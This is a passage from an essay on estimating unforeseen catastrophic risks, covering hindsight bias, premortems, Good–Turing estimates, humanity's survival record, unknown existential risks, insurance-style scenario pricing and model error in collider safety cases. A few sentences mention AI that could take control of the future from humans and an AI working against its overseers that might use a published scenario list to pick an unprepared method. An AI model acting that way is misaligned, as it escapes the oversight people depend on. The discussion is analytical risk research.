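The same formula gives a rough idea of how much of the measured effect could be rational. Fischhoff's four outcomes had an average probability of 25 per cent, and telling readers that one of them had happened raised the probability they gave it by 10.8 points. That revision would be correct for a reader whose uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 16 points, such as someone who thought the true chance was equally likely to be 9 or 41 per cent. That much doubt about an obscure war is reasonable, so Fischhoff's first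 experiment can't show that people revised too far.

His other experiments are harder to explain this way. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that it can be sensible to use the outcome when judging what other people knew, but not when judging what you would have thought yourself. A blog post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, disagrees about the second case, arguing that people who are unsure what they thought, and who generally trust their own judgement, should take the outcome as evidence that they had leaned towards it. One reader objected that a person's earlier probability is fixed. That is true, but her best guess about it can change, just as her guess about the height of a building can.

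The post's argument seems sound, but it probably can't explain the whole effect. Fischhoff asked different groups how likely the outcome was, what they would have thought without knowing it, and what other students thought. The outcome is good evidence about the strength of the two armies, but much weaker evidence about what a student would conclude from a description she can reread. If the argument explained the whole effect, the revisions should have been noticeably smaller for the second and third questions. They were almost the same for all three, at 10.8, 9.2 and 8.7 points, which suggests that people had trouble keeping the questions separate.

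In the drawbridge experiment, the planners put the yearly chance of a flood at about 9.1 per cent and the jurors at about 12.9 per cent, combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report for people on each side of the decision. A rise of 3.8 points would be correct for someone whose uncertainty about that chance had a standard deviation of about six points, so the jurors' estimates may have been reasonable. But the rise carried many of them over the 10 per cent threshold, and it did not justify their verdict, because the judge had told them to use only what was known when the city made its decision.

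Hedden could reply that real officials usually know more than a court hears. This is a good point about trials and public inquiries, but it applies less to the experiment, where planners and jurors heard almost the same evidence. He accepts that people may revise too far, or revise because they want to feel clever.

Some hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß and colleagues (2023), who found that people's memories of their estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned the values only of other, similar objects. Their estimates for new objects also improved. Someone who learns how often dams fail may thus make better forecasts but remember her own earlier opinions less accurately.

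The rational part of the effect could therefore be large when people judge how big a hazard was, but probably smaller when they judge who should have known. A historian counting surprises needs the second kind of judgement, so she should rely on forecasts written at the time. An analyst estimating next year's hazard should use both the disaster and the years without one as evidence.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

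If knowing an outcome makes people good at explaining it, planners might benefit from pretending to know one. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested this idea, which they called prospective hindsight, in 1989. They asked people to explain events, and separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People gave longer explanations, with more specific incidents, when the event was certain. Placing it in the past made little difference on its own.

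The psychologist Gary Klein based a planning exercise called the premortem on this idea, and described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Once a team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the leader then collects them by asking each person for one reason at a time. The team uses the list to improve the plan.

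Klein thinks that a premortem helps partly because it makes criticism acceptable. In one session, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest in it faded when the chief executive retired. People can find such things hard to say when everyone is supposed to be enthusiastic, so a premortem may bring out concerns that somebody already has but has not voiced.

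Klein also wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. The 1989 study does not support that claim, because it measured the number and kind of reasons people gave but did not check them against real outcomes. It therefore does not show whether a longer list contains more of the real dangers.

In a controlled test in 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an influenza outbreak, using a premortem or another method, such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. This would be an improvement if they had been overconfident, but no outbreak followed to show whether the plan worked.

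A team that has just spent an hour explaining an imagined failure of its project is in a poor position to say how likely failure is. Explaining how an outcome could happen can make it seem more likely, as the experiments on imagined election victories showed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock also reported in 2005 that experts who worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future sometimes gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

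A better test would randomly assign teams to a premortem or an ordinary review, have them write down their reasons and probabilities, and wait to see which projects failed and why. Nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to run this test on them, so the evidence would have to come from smaller projects. Until such results exist, it makes sense to use premortems to add dangers to a list, then estimate the probabilities of those dangers in a separate step.

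How the leader describes the failure may matter too. Castle Bravo's designers might not have learned much from being told that "the test went wrong", since they could already think of many ways that could happen. Suppose someone had told them that the bomb had exploded with 15 megatons instead of 6, and asked where the extra energy came from. The lithium-7 that they had treated as almost inert would have been an obvious place to look, but someone would first have had to think of asking about 15 megatons.

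## Putting a number on dangers that are not on the list

Even a good premortem will probably miss some dangers, so the team still needs to estimate a probability for the catch-all at the end of its list. People who estimate it by intuition tend to set it too low, as the mechanics did with the car that wouldn't start. Researchers have looked for a firmer basis in accident records, humanity's long survival, the history of how people discovered new dangers, and the losses that insurers expect from hypothetical disasters.

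### Causes that appear only once

The Good–Turing estimate uses past events to judge how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. It comes from the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who had to allow for patterns missing from their records. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to his wartime colleague Alan Turing. If *n* events have happened so far, and *n*₁ kinds of event have appeared exactly once, then the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about

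*n*₁ ÷ *n*.

Suppose a safety board has records of 40 accidents, and six of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next accident has a new cause is about 6 ÷ 40, or 15 per cent.

This works because an accident picked at random from the board's 40 has a 15 per cent chance of being one of the six whose cause appears only once. If the order of the accidents doesn't matter, the most recent one is as likely as any other to be one of those six. So a board that had seen only the first 39 had about a 15 per cent chance of being surprised by the cause of the fortieth, and its chance of being surprised by the forty-first should be almost the same.

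If a cause has probability *p*, the chance that it appears exactly once in *n* accidents is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the cause is absent from *n* − 1 accidents and then appears in the next one. Adding this up over every cause, including those nobody has seen, gives the chance of a surprise, which the board can estimate without knowing how many causes there are.

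The estimate is rough because there are so few accidents. Another 40 accidents from the same source could easily have included four or eight causes that appeared only once, which would give an estimate of 10 or 20 per cent.

The argument depends on a stable process, but the processes that produce accidents often change. If a railway replaces its signallers with software, its old accident records are little help in estimating how often the software will fail in new ways. Learning from accidents also changes the process. An airline that fixes each cause it discovers will have fewer accidents, but a larger share of the remaining ones will have new causes.

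The board also has to agree on what counts as the same cause. An investigator who files all 40 accidents under five broad headings, such as "human error", may find that every heading appears more than once, which gives an estimate of zero. A colleague who treats every chain of events as unique will count 40 causes that each appear once, which gives an estimate of 100 per cent. It helps to choose the categories in advance, according to the precautions they require, as it did when counting historical surprises.

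Even if the process is stable and the categories are good, "new" only means absent from the record. Some of the 15 per cent will be accidents that engineers had worried about for years, so the figure includes causes that were foreseen but had never occurred. It also counts accidents regardless of how much damage they do, so the new kinds might cause 1 per cent of the deaths or 90 per cent. There are no past existential catastrophes to count, so for these the formula gives zero divided by zero.

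### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity does have a long record of surviving without an existential catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to put an upper limit on the risk from natural causes. Their method covers dangers nobody has identified, because a species that has survived for a long time has survived every natural danger it faced. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers might leave something out.

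If the chance of extinction each year is *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. The chance would rise to one in ten if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000. The table shows the limits for three possible starting dates.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in a million chance |
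|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1 per cent per century. If the risk has varied over time, the same limits apply to its average.

The usual objection is observation selection. A species that dies out before it develops science never studies its own record, so every scientist will find that her species has survived, however dangerous its world. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a toy model in which half of 100 planets suffer a great catastrophe and intelligent life survives it one time in ten. Observers exist on the 50 planets that had no catastrophe and on 5 of the others. Only 5 of these 55 groups,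 or 9 per cent, will find a catastrophe in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that after modern humans appeared, some further step, such as the development of language or writing, had to happen before anyone could study the past. In their simplest model, this step is equally likely to happen in any year.

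The distortion is small in that model, even if the step usually takes billions of years. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that lived long enough to do science would mostly be those that took the step unusually early. Unlike humans, they would have a short history behind them. In the worst case, the correction multiplies the chance of a record as long as ours by 1 + *rt*. The limit of 1 in 87,000 then loosens to about 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

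The limits fail if observers need a fixed amount of time to develop. If no species can do science until it is 195,000 years old, every species that does science will have survived at least that long. Only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record would then be evidence about the risk, and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would be plausible. Nearly fixed timing, as when development takes many small steps that must happen in order, has almost the same effect.

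Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million, which doesn't affect the argument). They argue that anyone who believes humans were that lucky should also ask whether science could have arisen early by similar luck, and they think it would be overconfident to give that a smaller chance. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

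The archaeological evidence is weaker than it looks, because art is very different from science. Farming arose separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that some steps depended on a common trigger. If so, their timing was less random than in the simplest model.

Other species provide a better check, because humans could have existed whether or not those species died out. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, far below the limits based on 200,000 years of human survival. Species in the human family typically lasted about 620,000 years. If their risk was constant, their yearly chance of extinction was about 1 in 890,000, just below even the 1 in 870,000 limit.

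In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoid this problem by using the ages of planets and stars, instead of human survival, to estimate an upper limit on how often disasters destroy a whole planet or more. If such disasters were common, observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, because later planets would be less likely to last long enough to produce observers. Earth formed relatively late, so these disasters must be rare. This limit helps with cosmic catastrophes, but not with a disease that kills one species and leaves the planet intact.

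### Why the survival record can't cover new technology

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. The first 199,900 years of human history provide no evidence about the risk from newer technologies, because nobody could have died from them then. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and applying the same one-in-ten test to that record excludes only yearly extinction risks above about 2.8 per cent, or 1 in 36. For a technology that appeared last year, the test would exclude only risks above 90 per cent.

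Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If, for illustration, one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, even the lower of those odds would mean an extinction risk that year of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the researchers' most cautious limit on natural risk. Human-made risk could therefore exceed that limit even if nuclear wars rarely led to extinction.

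Some dangers, such as pandemics, are partly natural. Air travel can spread a new virus much faster than anything could in the Stone Age, though modern medicine can also stop it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that David Manheim examined estimates of natural pandemic risk and concluded that the link between the historical pattern and the present risk is very uncertain. The old limit is still of some use. Someone who thinks that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to believe that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be.

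The doomsday argument is bolder and is meant to cover every danger, old and new. In one form, it assumes that the present is a random moment in the history of humanity, which gives a 2.5 per cent chance that we are in the last 2.5 per cent of that history. A species that is 200,000 years old would therefore have a 2.5 per cent chance of having less than about 5,100 years left. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues rate the approach very low for rigour. It treats the present as a typical moment, although people know that it comes unusually soon after the invention of nuclear weapons.

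### What the scientists of 1930 would have missed

If humanity's survival so far can't put an upper limit on the risk from new technology, the history of discovery might help us estimate it. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) starts from a thought experiment in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. It would have missed most of the risks in his book. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, scientists began to discuss artificial intelligence seriously in the 1950s, and biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. Someone had suggested in 1896 that people could warm the climate, but most experts didn't see this as a danger until the 1980s.

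A few writers imagined dangers that a committee of scientists at the time would probably have left off its list. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and robots wipe out humanity in a 1920 play by Karel Čapek. Even if the committee had listed these dangers, it would have had no good way to estimate their probability.

The thought experiment is good evidence that a list made today is incomplete, but it doesn't show how much risk the missing dangers add. Nearly a century has passed without an existential catastrophe. If the dangers missing from the 1930 list posed a 3 per cent risk over that time, humanity had a 97 per cent chance of escaping them, and if they posed a 30 per cent risk, it had a 70 per cent chance. Survival was only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower figure, so it is weak evidence that the risk was low.

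Dickens goes further and argues that the dangers still to come may be worse than the known ones. He uses Ord's estimates of the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | When it became possible | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Always | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Always | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | Mid-twentieth century | 1 in 1,000 |
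| Climate change | Industrial age | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | Mostly in the future | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human goals | In the future | 1 in 10 |

The older dangers are small and the newer ones are large. If the trend continues, technologies that nobody has thought of yet could be more dangerous still. Some unknown dangers may already be possible. Dickens gives the example of nuclear winter, which people could have caused for decades before anyone realized it was possible. He says he is no more than 50 per cent confident in the overall argument.

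The trend is less solid than it seems. Dickens describes it mainly in terms of when people discovered each danger, but the estimates in the table match more closely when each danger became possible. Scientists proposed only in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, decades after they began to discuss artificial intelligence, yet Ord puts the risk from impacts far below the risk from AI. So there is little reason to expect a danger to be large just because it is newly discovered. The trend is also based on a handful of estimates by one person, and will reflect any tendency Ord has to worry more about technology than about nature.

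New dangers may also look large because people know so little about them. Ord has said that asteroid impacts might seem a very plausible cause of extinction to someone who didn't know that humanity had survived 2,000 centuries of them. Nobody has a comparable record for an engineered virus. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) counts this as the first human-made existential risk because the people involved could not be certain of that at the time.

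A high estimate may have been reasonable even if it later falls to zero. Experts who can't tell ten new technologies apart might give each a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, then learn that nine are harmless and the tenth has a 10 per cent chance. Nine of the ten estimates have fallen, but the total risk is almost unchanged. To show that people exaggerate new dangers, someone would have to follow a whole set of early estimates, not just a few famous false alarms, and find that they fell on average.

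Dickens considers three other objections. One is that all the important dangers may already be on the list, at least under broad headings. He doubts this because people kept discovering new dangers throughout the last century. He tried to write a complete classification and gave up after about a dozen categories, such as extinction from molecules that jam the machinery of living cells. The categories were too vague for estimating risks, and a detailed version would probably be too long to finish. Historical surprises involve the same trade-off, since a heading broad enough to include everything can obscure the mechanism that matters.

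Another objection is that people will become better at protecting themselves. Unknown technologies mostly lie decades ahead, and by then governments may take existential risks more seriously. According to Dickens, this was Ord's main reason for not estimating unforeseen risks higher. It seems a reasonable cause for optimism, but the response to Covid-19 suggests that governments can know about a danger for years without preparing for it.

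Dickens finds only one of the objections compelling, that superintelligent AI may matter more than any unknown danger. Such a system could take control of the future from humans or, if it shared their goals, protect them from most other threats. In either case, its actions would largely determine whether the unknown dangers mattered. Dickens is not confident in this argument either, because there could be an even more important consideration nobody has thought of.

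### One in thirty or one in a thousand

Very few people have published a number for unforeseen existential risks. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance, about 3.3 per cent, that an unforeseen human-made danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.1 per cent for "unknown consequences" in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, published in 2015. The second figure is slightly uncertain, because Dickens takes 0.1 per cent from the report but Aird (2020), in a database of such estimates, lists 0.5 per cent for an "uncertain risk" from the same report.

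If we take Pamlin and Armstrong's figure as 0.1 per cent, Ord's is 33 times as high. The two figures don't cover quite the same dangers. Ord lists known but speculative dangers separately, under "other anthropogenic risks", and gives them a further 1 in 50. Pamlin and Armstrong include some speculative dangers that people have already named. Vice mentions a video game so addictive that people die rather than stop playing, animals that become more intelligent than humans, and hostile aliens. Pamlin and Armstrong's category is broader in this respect, which makes the gap harder to explain.

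A comparison with their other estimates helps more.

| Danger, next 100 years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 0–10% |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% |

Ord nearly agrees with Pamlin and Armstrong about asteroids, for which astronomers have good data, but his estimate for nuclear war is 20 times theirs. Relative to nuclear war, though, the two estimates for unknown dangers are similar. Ord thinks unforeseen dangers are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and Pamlin and Armstrong think unknown ones are 20 times as likely. Much of the gap between the two estimates for unknown dangers therefore seems to come from a general disagreement about how easily a disaster becomes existential.

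Neither figure comes from a calculation that someone else could repeat. Ord warns that his estimates are not completely objective and are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Pamlin and Armstrong reason that many dangers, each extremely unlikely, can add up to a significant one. That is true, but the total depends on how many there are, and nobody has counted them. A thousand independent dangers with a chance of one in a million each would give a total of about 0.1 per cent, and ten thousand would give about 1 per cent.

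One way to test the figures is to work out what share of all existential risk each assigns to unforeseen dangers. Ord's share is about 18 per cent. But his thought experiment suggests that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks of the following century. If today's list missed half of the risk, unforeseen dangers should add as much risk as everything on the list combined, roughly 15 per cent. Ord must therefore think that people today are much better at foreseeing dangers than people were in 1930, or that they will deal with new ones much better. Both are possible, and he has argued for the second. His figure depends more on this assumption than on the thought experiment.

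In Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates, the share of risk from unknown dangers depends almost entirely on how large the risk from AI is. They make up about 77 per cent of the quantified risk if the risk from AI is zero, and about 1 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

Other writers saw the need for a catch-all category but didn't estimate its probability. A reader of Dickens's essay quotes the philosopher John Leslie, who feared "a nasty surprise like the Antarctic ozone hole". It is honest to leave out the number when so little is known. But an analyst who then calls the sum of the listed risks the total has given the catch-all a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than either published figure.

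### Pricing disasters that have never happened

An analyst can try to shrink the catch-all instead of guessing its size. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for the most capable AI systems. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed stories of possible disasters, and each new story moves a danger from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often each disaster would happen and what it would cost.

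The idea came from an existing American exercise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest insured losses from terrorism. Insurers have to estimate what they would lose in attacks the government has invented. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on a particular street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium. The instructions specify the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the districts the dust would reach. Each insurer then estimates the claims it would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

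To combine such estimates, Carpenter and colleagues multiply the yearly frequency of each kind of event by its average cost, and then add the results for observed and imagined events:

expected yearly loss = (frequency × cost of observed events) + (frequency × cost of imagined events).

The frequency of observed events is the number so far divided by the years of observation, while the underwriters supply the frequency of imagined events. The total is called the "process-knowable risk estimate" because it includes only what the process has identified.

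In an invented example, a city has had four attacks in 20 years, at an average cost of $50 million, so the observed part of its expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million a year. The underwriters think that one imagined attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and would cost $2 billion, and that another has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and would cost $10 billion. Each adds $20 million a year, which brings the total to $50 million, compared with $10 million from past attacks alone.

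The model also covers an analyst who notices some imaginable dangers without speculating systematically. If she notices a share *π* of the imagined risk, her estimate is too low by (1 − *π*) times that risk. In the example, an analyst who notices a quarter of that risk would miss $30 million and estimate $20 million.

This result measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' figure, so it doesn't prove that speculation improves estimates. If the underwriters are wrong about the $40 million, she may be closer to the truth. The model allows for random mistakes in their estimates of what imagined disasters would cost, but assumes that these mistakes average out to zero. That is a strong assumption for disasters with no record, especially given the unpacking effect, in which naming more causes can by itself raise an estimate.

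As a partial safeguard, the proposal has underwriters set the probabilities instead of the people who write the stories, so the underwriters can decide that a vivid story is almost impossible. Much the same separation makes sense after a premortem. Carpenter and colleagues show that the safeguard fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. One exaggerated scenario could then push the total over the threshold at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology, a mistake that someone who had never heard the story might have avoided.

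The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent. Insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost them, which they can work out from their policies and a map of Atlanta, without estimating how likely it is. For a catastrophe without precedent, the probability is usually harder to estimate than the cost, and under the proposal underwriters would have to estimate both. They would also have to decide how specifically to define the event they are pricing. The chance of a bomb on exactly that corner at exactly that hour is close to zero, so the useful figure is the chance of any similar attack, and underwriters may disagree about what counts as similar.

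This is still a proposal, with a mathematical model but no estimates from a real exercise on AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, August 2026) calls on the American government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise could be useful even without good probabilities, because a story with a clear turning point shows where somebody could have stopped the disaster, and the loss estimates would help insurers decide how much money to hold.

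Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that scenario writers may favour dramatic events or those that resemble past ones. They suggest using varied teams, but accept that some dangers will remain unimagined. The estimate leaves these out, so the catch-all still has no number. They also warn that a long list of scenarios could make its writers overconfident about how little is left. If the danger is an AI system that works against its overseers, publishing the list could help the system choose a method nobody has prepared for.

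A related problem is that the rule for when to stop requires the team to guess what it is trying to discover. Under the rule, the team should continue as long as the next story is worth more than the effort of writing it and estimating its risk. But the value of that story depends on dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The Good–Turing estimate could help a little. Suppose that ten teams independently submit ten scenarios each. If 30 of the 100 submissions describe a danger that appears only once, then about 30 per cent of further submissions from similar teams would be new, and it is too early to stop collecting them. If the figure falls to 2 per cent, the teams have covered most of what people like them can imagine, but they could still all miss the same danger. Ten teams of bomb designers in 1954 might have agreed on almost every way that Castle Bravo could go wrong and all left out the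 lithium-7.

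## When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even when a danger's calculated probability is so small that an analyst may feel safe crossing it off her list, the argument behind the figure may contain a model error, an unnoticed flaw in the theory, model or calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this possibility should change an estimate.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

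Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

In an example, Ord and colleagues give the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first half of the formula then contributes about one in a billion and the second half contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and it would have been almost the same if that figure had been one in a trillion.

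The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the report had put the chance at 10 per cent, the same assumptions would lower it only to 9.99 per cent. A mistake can make a danger look larger than it is, but correcting an estimate of one in a billion can lower it by at most one in a billion, and could raise it by far more.

It is hard to say how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 1 and 10 papers in 1,000 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results. Retractions miss unnoticed errors. Most of the errors found in the check were slips in rounding or copying, which may not have affected the conclusions. Neither figure measures how often a careful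 safety report reaches the wrong conclusion.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of the asteroid and the bodies that pull on it, and a calculation of its path. The theory and the model don't have to be perfectly correct, only adequate for the purpose. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

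P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

If these are 99.9, 99 and 99 per cent, the argument has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed.

An estimate can be wrong because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone makes a mistake in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood nuclear physics but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

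The division is useful because different checks catch different flaws. A second team that repeats the arithmetic using the same model may find a mistake in the units, but it will leave out the same reaction.

Estimates made with the same model can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic through a laboratory accident. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

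### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders, which smash particles together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and some people feared that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might pull in atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole planet became strange matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called this scenario "not plausible", but that questions about it multiplied in the media.

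Physicists reviewed the danger at the laboratory's request and concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. They also examined the cosmic-ray argument, which relies less on theory. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years even though many of them hit it with more energy than any collider can produce.

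One weakness of comparing collider collisions with cosmic rays hitting the Moon is that any strangelets could emerge at different speeds. A cosmic ray would send a strangelet onwards so fast that it might pass through the Moon harmlessly. The beams in a collider meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to react with the matter around it.

Arnon Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced strangelets, magnetic fields would slow them, forming stars would absorb them, and the strangelets would then destroy the stars. The team used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

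Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. That is the chance of a flaw, not a disaster, but it is over a million times the published risk.

Physicists also made mistakes in explaining the figure. The physicist Adrian Kent collected several in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Dar and colleagues had written that their limit made it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at that limit, 2 in a billion a year, running it that long would carry a 63 per cent chance of destroying the planet. The first version of the Brookhaven review described the limit as 100 million times lower than safety required, which implies that a 20 per cent risk each year would be safe.

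According to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the reviewers later accepted that every limit based on observation could fail if strangelets had particular unlucky properties. This did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in the safety case. It had treated Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for observation selection, the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

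Before the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, public concern shifted to microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with several arguments in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Any such black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and Earth would long ago have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, with no ill effect. Only a stable, neutral black hole could pass through Earth if made by a cosmic ray but stay behind if made by a collider.

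White dwarfs, the remnants of dead stars, are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Any black hole that could consume Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would consume a white dwarf much faster, yet astronomers see white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

This is a stronger argument because one mistake may not defeat it. The defences aren't fully independent, though, because they all rely to some extent on present-day physics. A safety case also covers only the machine it describes, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to repeat the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

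### The hardest number to estimate

The formula needs an estimate of how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed, and there is very little to base that estimate on. The table varies only this number, keeping the report's estimate of one in a billion and the one in a thousand chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
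| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A physicist could reasonably prefer the bottom rows. A mistake in a proof that the Earth is safe doesn't put the Earth in danger, and people often reach true conclusions through faulty arguments. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found fits this view, because the corrected limit was lower than the one Dar and colleagues published.

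Ord and colleagues accept that people have "very little idea" how likely disaster would be if the safety case were flawed, so they work backwards from the largest risk that would be acceptable. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths for the knowledge the LHC would bring. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they consider generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

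This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but physicists may be able to meet it. They could argue, for example, that hardly any conceivable law of nature would make colliders deadly and cosmic rays harmless. That argument would have its own chance of being flawed, so the result would again depend on how independent the arguments are. The formula therefore isn't enough to determine how dangerous the LHC was, but it does show that a published figure of one in a billion is not the whole risk unless somebody has also argued that a flaw would be harmless.

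A related objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the general problem, known as "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of a large enough disaster outweighs any ordinary benefit. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders differ because people had described ways they might cause a disaster, and switching the machine off would have avoided those risks.

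The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. Even if that argument had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, and the report's estimate of one in a billion were correct in that case, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

### The Space Shuttle

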